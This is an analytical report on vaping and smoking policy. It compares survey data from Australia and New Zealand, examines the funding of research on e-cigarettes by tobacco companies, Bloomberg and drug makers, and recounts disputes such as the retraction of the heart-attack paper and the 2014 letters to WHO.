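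The share of adults who use tobacco changed much less. The health ministry's survey, which counts heated tobacco as smoking, shows a fall from 18.2% in 2015 to 14.8% in 2022, then a rise to 15.7% in 2023. Most of the fall in cigarette sales therefore seems to come from people switching products. Whether that is a success depends on how harmful heated tobacco is, which can't be judged from the evidence on vaping because heated tobacco products, unlike e-cigarettes, contain tobacco leaf.

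### Australia's pharmacies and its black market

Australia has never allowed shops to sell nicotine vapes freely. From October 2021 the national government required a prescription for every purchase, including imports for personal use. But disposable vapes from China were easy to buy illegally, and vaping spread. The *National Drug Strategy Household Survey*, run by the government's health statistics agency (AIHW), reports that the share of people aged 14 and over who vaped rose from 2.5% in 2019 to 7.0% in 2022–23. Daily smoking fell from 11.0% to 8.3%.

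In July 2024 Australia restricted the sale of all vapes, with or without nicotine, to pharmacies. Since that October, adults have not needed a prescription for lower-strength vapes. *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), from the European nicotine policy website Clearing the Air, lists the conditions: the buyer must consult the pharmacist and can get at most a month's supply, in mint, menthol or tobacco flavour, with no more than 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre.

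AIHW's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* gives the first results since then. Daily smoking fell to 5.6% in 2025, while daily vaping barely changed, from 3.5% to 3.6%. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, less frequent vaping roughly halved, from 11.3% to 5.8%, but daily vaping fell only from 9.3% to 8.3%. The new rules may have put off casual users while most dependent users kept vaping.

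University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) reports that smoking among young people did not rise, despite warnings that restricting vapes would push them towards cigarettes. *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026), from the Australian anti-smoking programme Quit, adds that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had never smoked rose from 83.4% to 90.0%. The University's article also cautions that the survey changed provider in 2025 and that its response rate had not yet been published.

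Australian law has done little to control what people buy. Clearing the Air cites an official estimate that 95.7% of the vapes sold in Australia are illegal. In 2025, 34% of smokers also reported recently using illicit tobacco, twice the share in 2022–23. Shepparton News reports that tobacco excise rose by 112% between 2017 and 2025. By 2026 it made up A$30.57 of the A$42.99 price of a typical pack, so sellers who avoid it can make a large profit.

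Gangs have fought over this trade. Tobacco Reporter's *NSW Premier Backs Review of Tobacco Excise Tax* (2026) reports more than 125 firebombings in Victoria linked to illegal tobacco. It also reports that federal excise revenue fell from A$7.8 billion in 2024–25 to A$4.1 billion in 2025–26. In The Queenslander's *Couple’s tax fix plea as tobacco fire guts cafe dream* (2026), a Melbourne couple describe losing their café when someone set fire to the tobacco shop next door.

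Vape restrictions and tax probably both contribute to the black market, though tax alone is enough to explain the illegal trade in cigarettes. In 2026, a Senate committee recommended that Australia adopt rules like New Zealand's, freeze the excise and consider cutting it. The committee's majority came from the Liberal-led opposition, and Labor and Greens senators dissented.

Wastewater data seems to contradict the survey. AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* reports that the national statistics bureau used nicotine in wastewater to estimate that total nicotine consumption rose by 40% between 2017 and 2025, and that four-fifths of it was illegal by 2025. The population grew by 14%, so consumption per person rose by about 23%. Chapman, the critic of the 95% estimate, answers that surveys count users while wastewater measures the amount they use, and that the remaining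 smokers may be smoking more. That is possible, especially with cheap illegal cigarettes on sale. Wastewater nicotine also comes from vapes, pouches and gum. Cancer Council Australia points out that the data reflect samples from August to October 2024, which is too early to judge the new rules.

Enforcement has since increased. HeadTopics' *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows* reports 1,300 shop closures and a fall in the illicit tobacco market from 5,972 to 5,893 tonnes, or 1.3%. The official estimate has a lower bound of 4,453 tonnes, so the 79-tonne fall is well within the uncertainty.

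### New Zealand's open sale

New Zealand also treated the sale of nicotine vapes as illegal until 2018, when a court ruling opened the market. The health ministry then told smokers that vaping was much less harmful than smoking. A 2020 law banned advertising, prohibited sales to under-18s, and restricted most flavours to specialist shops.

In New Zealand, daily smoking among people aged 15 and over fell from 16.4% in 2011/12 to 5.9% in 2025/26, according to the Ministry of Health's *Smoking and vaping* (2026). Robert Beaglehole, a former WHO director who chairs the charity ASH in New Zealand, calculated with two colleagues that smoking declined by 3.5% a year before 2018 and by 17.9% a year from 2018 to 2023. These figures are reported in *نيوزيلندا* (2026), an Arabic article from the pro-vaping news site Vaping Post, which adds that other researchers disputed the interpretation in the journal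 that published it. Beaglehole and one of the two colleagues, Bonita, argue in *Public health doesn't depend on quit-or-nothing* (2026) that the same approach could end smoking within a generation if other countries adopted it.

New Zealand also raised tobacco tax by 10% a year for a decade, up to 2020. A high cigarette price may reduce smoking more when there is a cheap legal substitute, and half of daily vapers say they vape because it costs less than tobacco. The tax and vapes would then be joint causes, and no calculation of the trend could separate their effects.

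The timing also complicates the simplest account, that more vaping led to less smoking. PHCC, a New Zealand public health research centre, observed that daily smoking stayed at 6.8% or 6.9% in three consecutive surveys, from 2022/23 to 2024/25. Vaping was still increasing then. Smoking fell again in 2025/26, when vaping did not rise. The country missed its target of less than 5% by 2025, and 13.9% of Māori adults still smoke every day. *Are we there yet?*, an editorial in the New Zealand Medical Journal, attributes part of the failure to the roughly 6,000 shops that sell tobacco. Parliament had voted in 2022 to close most of them, cut the nicotine in cigarettes and ban sales to anyone born from 2009, but a new government repealed these measures in 2024 before they took effect.

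The ministry's figures on who vapes allow a rough comparison of benefit and harm. Former smokers who vape daily make up 6.3% of adults, and daily vapers who never smoked make up 2.7%. Leaving out dual users and any gateway effect, vaping that does 5% of the harm of smoking improves health overall if more than about 7% of those former smokers would otherwise still be smoking. If vaping does a third of the harm, the share needed rises to 48%. The comparison group in the English quitting trial suggests that the actual share is about 56%. New Zealand therefore probably gained on health alone, though by much less if the higher estimate of harm is right.

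The downsides in New Zealand fell mainly on young people. In ASH's yearly survey of pupils aged 14 and 15, daily vaping rose from 3.1% in 2019 to 9.6% in 2021, and 61% of the daily vapers had never smoked, according to Tiatia, a journalist for Te Ao Māori News. RNZ's *Youth vaping rates halve within two years, 'negligible' number smoking* (2025) gives a peak of 10.1% in 2022 and a fall to 7.1% by 2025. In Filter's *New Zealand Embraces Vapes to Cut Smoking—and Cuts Youth Vaping*, ASH's policy adviser, Ben Youdan, credits the fall to heavier fines for selling to minors, sales through adults-only shops, and limits on flavour names. Filter's publisher has taken money from the tobacco and vaping industries. The government also banned disposables and restricted displays in June 2025, but pupils answered that year's survey at about the same time, so those rules can't explain the fall.

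Some researchers think vaping slowed the decline in teenage smoking in New Zealand. Egger, David and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in smoking prevalence among 14–15-year-old adolescents*, compared the trend before and after vaping appeared there (an interrupted time series). University of Auckland's *Vaping widening inequities in youth smoking* (2025) describes a later analysis by ethnic group, covering almost 600,000 pupils, which found that progress slowed most among Māori and Pacific teenagers. The main weakness is that the researchers dated the emergence of vaping to 2010, although few pupils vaped daily even in 2019, as SEATCA's *Vaping has slowed progress in cutting teen smoking in NZ* explains. Something else may have slowed the decline in the early 2010s. By 2025/26, only 0.3% of 15- to 17-year-olds smoked daily.

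### One comparison, two winners

Comparing Australia and New Zealand is the closest thing to a natural experiment on vaping policy. They are neighbours with similar health systems, high tobacco taxes and plain packaging, and they started with nearly the same smoking rate. The figures below come from their national health and drug surveys.

| Percentage of people | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
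| Smoked daily, 2019 or 2019/20 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Smoked daily, 2022–23 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Smoked daily, 2025 or 2025/26 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Vaped daily, 2025 or 2025/26 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Vaped daily at ages 18–24, same years | 8.3 | 25.7 |

Researchers often analyse such figures using difference-in-differences. This method assumes that, without different policies, smoking would have fallen by the same number of percentage points in both countries, and attributes any gap to policy. Over the first period, smoking fell by 5.1 points in New Zealand and 2.7 in Australia, a gap of 2.4 points in favour of New Zealand's approach. Over the second, it fell by 0.9 points in New Zealand and 2.7 in Australia, a gap of 1.8 points in favour of Australia's approach. Over the whole six years, daily smoking roughly halved in both countries.

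The harm-reduction camp made its claim when only data from the first period were available. Scoop's *New Zealand’s Bold Policies Slash Smoking Rates Twice As Fast As Australia’s*, a press release from February 2025, is typical. GSTHR, whose publisher has taken grants from a foundation that Philip Morris International funded, wrote that Australian smoking had plateaued. Academics argued over the same comparison in the journal *Addiction* that year. One reply was titled "Oversimplification of a complex public health issue that serves exploitative industry interests", according to the bibliography in Tobacco in Australia's *Population-level benefits and harms of increasing e-cigarette use*.

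The precautionary camp cites the second period as support for its position. Génération Sans Tabac's *Australia* (2026), from a French anti-smoking body, presents the 2025 survey as refuting the idea that strict vape rules keep people smoking. Its best evidence, in the last two rows of the table, is that Australia reached a similar smoking rate with a third as much daily vaping and far fewer young adults dependent on nicotine.

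Supporters of harm reduction can point out that hundreds of thousands of Australians vape daily, nearly all of them illegally, and that some must have switched from cigarettes. If so, the country got part of the benefit of vaping from a black market, along with untested products and the firebombings. New Zealand has an illicit trade too, and its associate health minister, Casey Costello, conceded in Tobacco Reporter's *New Zealand Tobacco Sales Fall More Than 20%* (2026) that black-market cigarettes may account for part of the recent drop in legal sales.

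### How far countries can be compared

Comparisons between countries are most useful for disproving sweeping predictions, such as that selling vapes openly would inevitably stop smoking from falling, or that restricting them would inevitably make it rise. Adult smoking in New Zealand fell to a record low while vapes were sold openly, and restricting vapes to pharmacies did not make smoking rise in Australia.

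It is very hard to estimate how much one policy achieved by comparing two countries when half a dozen policies are changing at once. Governments also choose when to act. India banned vapes when hardly anyone used them, while Australia and New Zealand tightened their rules after a surge among teenagers. A fashion usually fades on its own, so rules introduced near its peak tend to look effective. And where vaping or cheap tobacco is illegal, people may hide their use from survey interviewers, which would make use in strict countries look lower than it is.

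Comparing states within one country would be more informative, since the national tax and the survey are the same in every state. Australia may now allow such a comparison. New South Wales and Queensland have been closing illegal tobacco shops aggressively, whereas Victoria began only in September 2026. If vaping and smoking fall sooner in the first two states, enforcement probably contributed. If smokers in those states mostly give up illegal vapes and keep smoking, the harm-reduction camp will have much better evidence than it has now.

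## Money and credibility

People who argue about the evidence on vaping, such as the Australian and New Zealand surveys, often end up arguing about who paid for it. Tobacco companies have funded some members of the harm-reduction camp, both directly and through a foundation that one of the companies created. Many organizations in the precautionary camp receive money from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York.

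### The foundation that Philip Morris paid for

In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI) pledged $80 million a year for twelve years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Derek Yach became its president. The foundation paid for research on ending smoking, much of it about vapes and other substitutes, and for work on what tobacco farmers could do as demand fell. When an interviewer asked Yach about the conflict of interest, he said he saw it more as "a confluence of interest", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*.

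WHO refused to work with the foundation and advised governments to do the same. It had recent grounds for distrust, because two months before the launch Reuters had published internal documents that showed PMI trying to weaken the treaty Yach had helped to write. The anti-poverty charity BRAC later returned its grant, and a journal withdrew a special issue after its editors learned where the foundation's money came from.

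The foundation promised in its bylaws to be independent of its funder. But in 2020 an amended agreement with PMI replaced "free from influence" with "free from improper influence". PMI could also apply pressure more simply, by paying less. It cut its yearly payment from $80 million to $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022.

Cliff Douglas took over the foundation in October 2023. He had sued cigarette makers and led the campaign to ban smoking on aircraft, and he accepted the job only after the board agreed to end its relationship with PMI. PMI paid a final $122.5 million on top of that year's $17.5 million, which brought its total to $407 million, well under half of the original pledge. Douglas liked to say that he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo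 and Website* (2024), an article on the pro-vaping news site Vaping Post. In May 2024 the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking. Douglas left in a restructuring a year later.

WHO repeated its advice within weeks of the name change. Deborah Arnott, then head of ASH in Britain, also considered the foundation tainted, according to Newsday. Her charity supports vaping for smokers, so the objection to tobacco money does not come only from the precautionary camp.

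The lump sum did remove PMI's main source of leverage, because the company can't cut a payment it has already made. Global Action is now funded mostly by investments bought with PMI's money, and had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025. But Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* points out that the organization's bylaws still allow it to accept tobacco money, and it inherited many of the people and projects that Yach's foundation had chosen.

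Several sources in the vaping debate depend partly on this money. Global Action gave *Filter*'s publisher $127,308 in 2024 to support "communication about tobacco harm reduction", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. Global Action also funds Knowledge-Action-Change, which runs GSTHR, and the work of Ian Irvine, a Canadian economist who criticized the 2025 COP. Some of its grants are less contentious, such as $169,195 to a New York hospital group to help smokers in Queens quit.

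The Bath research group behind Tobacco Tactics is itself a partner in STOP, an industry watchdog funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies. The sums above come mostly from tax returns, which anyone can check. STOP also concludes in *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) that Global Action is still a "science lobby group" for the industry, but that is a matter of interpretation.

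Juul has paid for research more directly. According to a 2021 New York Times report, the company paid the *American Journal of Health Behavior* $51,000 for an issue made up of eleven studies it had funded, and three members of the editorial board resigned. Selya, in *The State of Academic Research on Nicotine, Part 1*, cites an analysis of toxicants in vapers' bodies by her "Pinney & Juul colleagues". (Pinney is a consultancy that has worked for Juul.) Juul needed some of this research to win premarket authorization.

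### Bloomberg's campaign and the Philippine regulator

On 10 September 2019, near the peak of the lung injury outbreak, Bloomberg Philanthropies (2019) announced a $160 million campaign to ban all flavoured e-cigarettes and stop companies from marketing vapes to children. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids would lead it for three years. Michael Bloomberg had already committed nearly $1 billion to fighting tobacco, but this was his first such programme in the United States, according to KFF Health News' *Bloomberg Targets Vaping Epidemic With $160M Push To Ban Flavored Cigarettes* (2019). The money would fund lobbying at all levels of government and help states and cities that faced lawsuits over their bans. Newsday reports that Bloomberg money for the American campaign totalled $300 million and that the groups involved helped persuade five states to ban flavoured vapes.

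Bloomberg's influence reaches beyond campaign groups. Tobacco Reporter's *Bloomberg joins flavor fight* notes that he was WHO's global ambassador for noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease. The dean of the Johns Hopkins public health school, which is named after him, urged universities to shun Yach's foundation. When Bloomberg launched his campaign against youth vaping, he said that vaping was "as bad, if not worse, than smoking", according to WABC's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $160 million to stop kids from vaping, using e-cigarettes* (2019). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which he funds, does not claim that vaping is as bad as smoking.

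The harm-reduction camp's favourite example of Bloomberg's reach comes from the Philippines. In 2016 the country's Food and Drug Administration applied for and received $150,430 from The Union, a health organization in Paris that Bloomberg Philanthropies funds. The agency's head told Congress in March 2021 that it had used the money mainly to hire temporary staff to draft its tobacco control policies, according to Journalnews' *FDA urged to reject foreign money influencing local policy*. In October 2020, one of the agency's officers had first denied that it had received foreign grants, then said a superior had told him not to answer, before a more senior official admitted the grants, according to Manila Bulletin's *Conflict of interest, unanswered questions prompt solons* (2020).

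The politicians who investigated the grant had interests too. Deogracias Victor Savellano, who initiated the inquiry, represented a province that contains the self-styled tobacco capital of the Philippines, according to *Philippines tobacco industry's laboratory rat*, by the Philippine news organization VERA Files. His resolution in the House Committee on Good Government and Public Accountability already described the money as payment for "specific and predefined policies" against a legitimate industry. Another VERA Files article, *Emasculating FDA*, describes the inquiry as part of an effort to justify moving vape regulation to the trade department, which a 2022 law did. One House member called the grant "tantamount to bribery", according to *Philippines Lawmakers Push Back Against Bloomberg*, in the trade magazine Tobacco Asia.

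"Bribery" seems the wrong word for a grant that paid staff salaries, and regulators in poorer countries often need outside help to stand up to large companies. But an agency that has to weigh vapes against cigarettes should not let an organization that campaigns for vape bans pay the people who draft its rules, and it certainly should not hide the arrangement. If Philip Morris had paid the same drafters, the precautionary camp would have been outraged and could have cited Article 5.3, which does not cover donors who want stricter rules. The committee's recommendation that health agencies disclose outside funding and possible conflicts was sensible, whatever its members' motives.

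### Drug companies and governments

Companies that make nicotine replacement and other stop-smoking medicines also pay for research on smoking. Robert West co-wrote the study that linked vaping with more successful attempts to quit in England. In *Evaluation of the London Smoking Cessation Transformation Programme* (Jackson, Beard and colleagues), he declares research or consultancy work for Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson, and no ties to tobacco or e-cigarette companies. A university record of the Royal College of Physicians' 2024 chapter on the tobacco industry lists Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson under funding. These examples count against the idea that drug company money goes with hostility to vaping, which one might expect because vapes compete with the companies' medicines.

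American government money supports researchers who disagree with each other. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health have funded Thomas Eissenberg, who led the 2020 attack on the 95% estimate, according to the funding statement in *Time course of changes in inflammatory and oxidative biomarkers in lung tissue*, by Alzoubi, Khabour and colleagues. The FDA also funds Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the senior author of the Cochrane review, as she declares in the review by Begh and colleagues. Michael Cummings, an American researcher who favours harm reduction, complains that money to study it can be hard to get. If he is right, public funding may affect the literature by preventing some studies from taking place, and comparing published results would not detect that effect.

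### Conclusions by source of funding

*A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (Pisinger et al., 2019) examined 94 laboratory studies of vaping liquid, aerosol and their effects on cells. Two assessors read the abstracts without knowing who had written them. Potentially harmful effects or substances were found in 95.1% of the studies without a conflict of interest, 39.4% of those with one, and 7.7% of those with ties to tobacco companies. The odds of finding no harm were 67 times as high for studies with industry ties.

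The gap is too large to dismiss, but the exact ratio is very imprecise. The percentages imply that only three of the studies without a conflict found no harm, which is why the confidence interval runs from 8 to 553. "Potentially harmful" is also an easy standard to meet, since nearly any heated aerosol contains something harmful in a large enough dose. A study that found a trace of formaldehyde and one that found as much as in cigarette smoke could both count as finding harm. The 95.1% figure is therefore not evidence that vaping is nearly as dangerous as smoking.

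Campaigners have made the result sound even stronger. Pisinger and colleagues also reported an odds ratio of 91.5 for finding no harm, comparing studies with a strong or moderate conflict of interest to those without one. *Tobacco and vaping industry skews studies to favor its commercial interests* (2024), from France's National Committee Against Smoking, describes the conflicted studies as "91.5 times more likely" to report less harm. That is impossible because about 5% of the studies without a conflict found no harm. Even if every conflicted study had found none, they would have done so only about 20 times as often.

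*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, a broader review by Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, classified 826 journal articles from 1992 to 2016 by whether they supported replacing cigarettes with other nicotine products.

| Declared funding or ties | Supportive | Neutral or mixed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| E-cigarette companies | 93% | 4% | 4% |
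| Drug companies | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| No industry | 41% | 10% | 49% |

The last row shows that researchers with no declared industry money were almost evenly divided and wrote roughly two-thirds of all the supportive articles. Company money cannot explain why so many of them support harm reduction. By the review's figures, the odds of an article being supportive were nearly four times as high for British authors as for American authors, a larger difference than the one linked with drug company funding.

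Other reviews report the same pattern. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* (Martínez, Fu and colleagues, 2018) found that publications with a declared conflict, mostly with drug companies, were about twice as likely to reach conclusions favourable to vaping. *The fallacy of science is science* found that the odds of a favourable result were about 30 times as high with tobacco industry ties and about 3 times as high with drug company ties.

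These reviews can't show whether money changes what researchers conclude or companies choose researchers who already agree with them. Choosing sympathetic researchers is less sinister, but it still distorts the literature by helping one side publish more. In a 2016 letter to *Preventive Medicine* with "ideology versus evidence" in its title, the chemist Leon Kosmider challenged the claim that conflicts of interest undermine e-cigarette research. The reply, *Reading the conflict of interest statement* (2016), argued that reading the statement was as important as reading the results. That seems too strong. A conflict is a reason to read the results more carefully, but they may still prove sound, as with the Cochrane review, whose conclusions did not depend on industry-funded trials.

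### Profit and purpose

None of this tests the harm-reduction camp's complaint about Bloomberg. Hendlin and colleagues looked for funding from companies, so an article by one of Bloomberg's grantees would normally belong in the "no industry" row. A repeat of the study could treat campaigning foundations as a separate category, and the articles they funded would probably not be evenly divided.

Some researchers in the harm-reduction camp go further and argue that a cause biases people as much as money does. In *Retailers' knowledge of tobacco harm reduction*, a 2010 study, Carl Phillips and his colleagues declared that their wish to promote harm reduction was itself an interest. They called it "naive" to think that conflicts of interest come only from funding. The argument is fair, though it also suited them, since a smokeless tobacco company partly supported their group.

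A vape company can still make money if its flavours lead children to smoke, whereas Bloomberg gains nothing and fails at his own aim if flavour bans send adults back to cigarettes. He therefore has a reason to change course that the company lacks. But he can only act on it if he learns that the bans are failing, and a group that lives on a grant to ban flavoured vapes will find it hard to report halfway through that the bans were a mistake. Bloomberg's money therefore deserves some suspicion, but less than tobacco money does.

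### Yach and Cummings

Yach told NPR in 2025 that his former colleagues had "excommunicated" him (GBH). He had taken hundreds of millions of dollars from a cigarette company for his foundation, and people who avoid tobacco money on principle could hardly have kept working with him, whatever the merits of his argument.

The treatment of Cummings is harder to defend. He has testified against tobacco companies more than 200 times, and the financial interest he declares in papers such as *Perceived relative harm of heated tobacco products (IQOS), e-cigarettes, and cigarettes* is payment as an expert witness for people suing cigarette makers. Yet he told NPR that opponents have called him and others "shills for the cigarette companies", and that many in tobacco control have shunned him for wanting a debate about vaping.

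Stella Bialous, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told NPR that many of her colleagues see the debate as a tobacco company strategy to "divide and conquer". The companies may well have wanted such a split, but that doesn't show that either side is wrong about vaping. Glantz (2025), in *Ecig enthusiasts acting more and more like tobacco and global warming deniers*, says his opponents do not work for the industry but follow its "old playbook" by defending e-cigarettes after the case against them has become solid. People accused of taking industry money can publish their accounts, but the charge of resembling the industry is much harder to answer, because anyone who keeps disagreeing with Glantz seems to confirm it.

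### The heart-attack paper

In June 2019 Dharma Bhatta and Glantz used the PATH survey to report in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* that people who vaped every day had more than twice the odds of having had a heart attack as people who neither vaped nor smoked. Rodu and Plurphanswat (2019) asked the journal in a July letter to consider retracting the paper. Brad Rodu, a professor at the University of Louisville, has long received research grants from tobacco companies.

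They objected that PATH had recorded when people had their first heart attack and when they started vaping, and that many of the heart attacks came first. According to *Medical journal retracts article linking vaping to heart attacks*, in the British retail trade magazine SLR, most of the 38 patients in question had their heart attack an average of ten years before they tried a vape.

Bhatta and Glantz had partly anticipated this. They repeated the analysis using only heart attacks from 2007 onwards, when vapes reached the American market, and the estimates stayed about the same but were no longer statistically significant. The repeat analysis still counted someone who had a heart attack in 2009 and took up vaping in 2012, perhaps to stop smoking. A peer reviewer had asked for a check that used each person's own dates, and the editors later admitted that nobody had confirmed that Bhatta and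 Glantz ran it.

The editors now asked for that check, but the authors could not do it because the University of Michigan had ended UCSF's access to the restricted data. They had published some sample sizes without permission, which Glantz called "a blunder". Sixteen researchers, including Abrams, Cummings, Hajek, McNeill and Warner, wrote to the journal to support Rodu's position. On 18 February 2020 the journal retracted the paper because the authors had missed its deadline and the editors feared that the conclusion was unreliable. The editors did not allege misconduct.

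Glantz defends the paper as accurate in *Journal of American Heart Association caves to pressure from e-cig interests*. He argues that the journal should have published the criticism with a reply, as journals normally do, and that retraction is for misconduct. Journals also retract papers for honest errors that make the findings unreliable. Glantz also says the paper never claimed that vaping caused the heart attacks. But he had announced it in a blog post titled *More evidence that e-cigs cause heart attacks, this time from PATH*, and the paper advised against recommending vapes to smokers at risk of a heart attack, according to Dobkowski (2019) in *Paper on e-cigarette use and MI risk retracted*.

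He has a better case against Rodu's own analysis, published in another journal, *Addiction*. Rodu and Plurphanswat reclassified people who had a heart attack before they started vaping as non-vapers, but made no matching change for smokers. Occasional vaping then seemed to cut the odds of a heart attack by more than 80%, which is biologically implausible. That is a good reason to distrust the reanalysis, but it doesn't make the original result sound. When Bhatta and Glantz followed people over time, which avoids the timing problem, they found no significant link between vaping and new heart attacks, though there may have been too few cases to detect one.

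Both sides also attacked each other's character. Glantz pointed to Rodu's grants. He also noted that Abrams and Raymond Niaura had declared no competing interests although both were on an advisory council of Yach's foundation, which they should have disclosed. On the other side, the vaping website Planet of the Vapes (2020) concluded that Bhatta and Glantz were either "grossly inept" or "outright liars". None of these accusations was relevant to whether the heart attacks came before or after the vaping.

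### What disclosure can settle

Readers need to know who paid for a study but often cannot find out. Of the 404 publications that Martínez and colleagues examined, 37% had no disclosure statement, including 16 of the 25 editorials. Another 18 declared no conflict of interest but acknowledged financial support from a drug, tobacco or e-cigarette company.

A funding declaration can also be accurate and still tell most readers little. In the 2026 paper *Smoking Cessation Inertia in Diabetes Care*, Yusuff Adebisi declares a scholarship and a fellowship from Knowledge-Action-Change, "an independent public health organization" funded by Global Action, "an independent US non-profit". A declaration in *Impact of Electronic Cigarette Use on the Oral Microbiota* is almost identical. Only a reader who already knows Global Action's history would connect these awards with Philip Morris. Journals could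 fix this by asking authors to name the original source of the money.

Disclosure statements don't cover other loyalties. Hendlin and colleagues all worked at the UCSF centre where Glantz was a leading figure, and they thanked him for advice on the data analysis. Their paper was about a dispute in which he was among the best-known participants. They declared no conflicts of interest, which was correct under the usual rules.

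Even complete disclosure would not have shown whether Rodu was right about the heart attacks. The dates were in the PATH data, and the editors could have asked a third team with access to do the check the journal wanted, using a method both sides had agreed on in advance. Instead, they set a deadline for authors who could no longer access the data.

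## How the movement handled the disagreement

The two camps' differences first drew wide attention in 2014, with the two letters to Margaret Chan at WHO. They were still quarrelling in public almost six years later, when a journal retracted the heart-attack paper in 2020.

### The letters of 2014

The harm-reduction letter, *Reducing the toll of death and disease from tobacco* (Abrams, Axéll and colleagues, 2014), is dated 26 May and became public three days later. Its 53 signatories wanted to influence the COP's sixth session, due later that year. They asked WHO to set targets for smoking rather than nicotine use, to favour taxes in proportion to risk, and to accept advertising aimed at adult smokers. They also asked it not to apply the FCTC's articles on second-hand smoke and tobacco advertising to vapes. They thought safer products might save "hundreds of millions of lives".

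The 129 people who answered on 16 June defended WHO's more cautious approach. They wanted manufacturers to submit data on safety and effectiveness, and governments to restrict marketing and protect bystanders. Vapes might then serve as a supervised aid to quitting if the evidence supported that use. They cited Australia, Brazil and Turkey, which all had bans or near-bans, as examples of success.

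The May signatories cited no studies. The June signatories pointed this out and supplied more than 40 references, but later research has weakened claims made by both groups. The May signatories said they knew of no credible evidence for the gateway hypothesis, that vaping leads to smoking. Dozens of studies have since linked vaping with later smoking, though vaping may not be the cause. The June signatories could cite only one randomized trial, which had found vapes no better than nicotine replacement. Cochrane's review now covers 80 trials and finds vapes more effective.

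Each group also neglected what worried the other. The May signatories mentioned tobacco companies only to warn that an advertising ban would help them, although several of the companies were already selling e-cigarettes. The June signatories wrote at length about the companies but said almost nothing about smokers who fail to quit by other means.

The letters themselves were fairly polite, though the June signatories put "specialists" in quotation marks when describing their opponents. Stanton Glantz, who signed the June letter, had been blunter a week earlier in *Some Comments on the May 26 letter from public health specialists* (Glantz, 2014). He called the May letter the "Bates letter" after Clive Bates, a former director of ASH in Britain, who he said had organized it. He was "shocked" by some of the names and wondered whether, within two years, they would regret signing.

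Glantz also called England "a giant experiment" that would show how vapes affected quitting and youth smoking, and he accepted that other countries might relax their restrictions if the results were good. But neither he nor his opponents said in advance which results would count as good, and they have since drawn opposite conclusions from the English figures.

At least three of the June signatories later moved towards supporting harm reduction. Harry Lando was one of the fifteen past presidents who made the American case for it in 2021, and Robert Beaglehole and Ruth Bonita now argue that New Zealand's approach could end smoking within a generation.

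At its sixth session, the COP invited governments to consider prohibiting or otherwise regulating vapes, which left the choice to each country. Neither group got everything it wanted, but the decision was closer to the June letter because it treated vapes as a matter for the treaty and did not recommend them to smokers.

### Two camps or four positions

For *The Strategic Use of Evidence in UK E-Cigarettes Policy Debates* (2018), Hawkins and Ettelt interviewed nine people from government, universities and health charities between June and November 2015, when the argument over the 95% figure was at its height. All nine said they followed the evidence, and all were confident it supported them.

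Hawkins and Ettelt argued that the two camps disagreed because they were asking different questions. People who help smokers quit wanted to know whether vapes were safer than cigarettes and whether they worked as a way to quit. People in general public health wanted to know how vapes would affect non-smokers and existing tobacco laws. Each camp could find good studies on its own question and conclude that the other was ignorant or biased. Hawkins and Ettelt therefore doubted that more evidence would end the dispute. They recommended "frame reflection", in which each side tries to see the problem as the other sees it.

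This explains much of the 2014 exchange. It is less helpful where the camps disagree about a question that matters to both, such as whether vaping causes young people to smoke.

The best evidence on the split comes from Scotland, which passed a law on vapes in 2016. Smith, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates*, analysed 121 responses from organizations to two public consultations and interviewed 26 people, mostly after the law had passed. Interviewees called the debate "nasty" and "horrible". One academic said that people in public health used to know that the enemy was the tobacco industry, but were now fighting each other. A pharmacy representative described abandoning a joint statement with a health organization, and said such a statement would once have been easy to write.

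Yet Smith and colleagues found four positions rather than two:

- Some people put harm reduction first and wanted few rules. Many of them had a financial interest in vapes.
- Some worried that vapes would lead children to smoke or make smoking look normal again.
- Some mainly wanted to keep tobacco companies out of health policy.
- A few objected to nicotine addiction in itself and wanted to regulate vapes much like tobacco.

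Most interviewees held one or both of the middle two views, and many were unsure. Evidence could change their minds. For example, one health service organization had wanted strong rules because it feared a gateway effect, but it relaxed its position when several years of British data did not show one.

The organizations also agreed more than their descriptions of the debate suggest. The table counts the positions of the 19 organizations in the interview sample that were not companies or trade bodies, based on details from Smith and colleagues.

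| Proposed restriction | For | Against | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to under-18s | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Advertising | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Vaping in public places | 7 | 6 | 6 |

They were evenly split only on vaping in public places. In *E-Cigarettes: A Disruptive Technology?*, Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019) analyzed the same consultations more widely, covering 90 health organizations, and found much the same pattern. They suggest that these organizations may have missed chances to campaign together on points they agreed on.

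The debate felt hostile even though most people seemed to be in the middle. Smith and colleagues blame press coverage that sorted everyone into two sides, and the efforts of people with settled views to recruit the rest. One NHS interviewee had become wary of asking an academic for advice, because others would assume the NHS had adopted that academic's position.

The two studies probably differ partly because the researchers chose their interviewees differently. Hawkins and Ettelt looked for people who were prominent in the national debate, and they warned that two camps could not capture every view. Smith and colleagues chose interviewees from organizations that had answered a consultation, including local authorities and pharmacists. A debate can have two prominent camps as well as a large, undecided group. But the size of the middle group is uncertain because, as one interviewee noted,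 people like to describe themselves as moderate.

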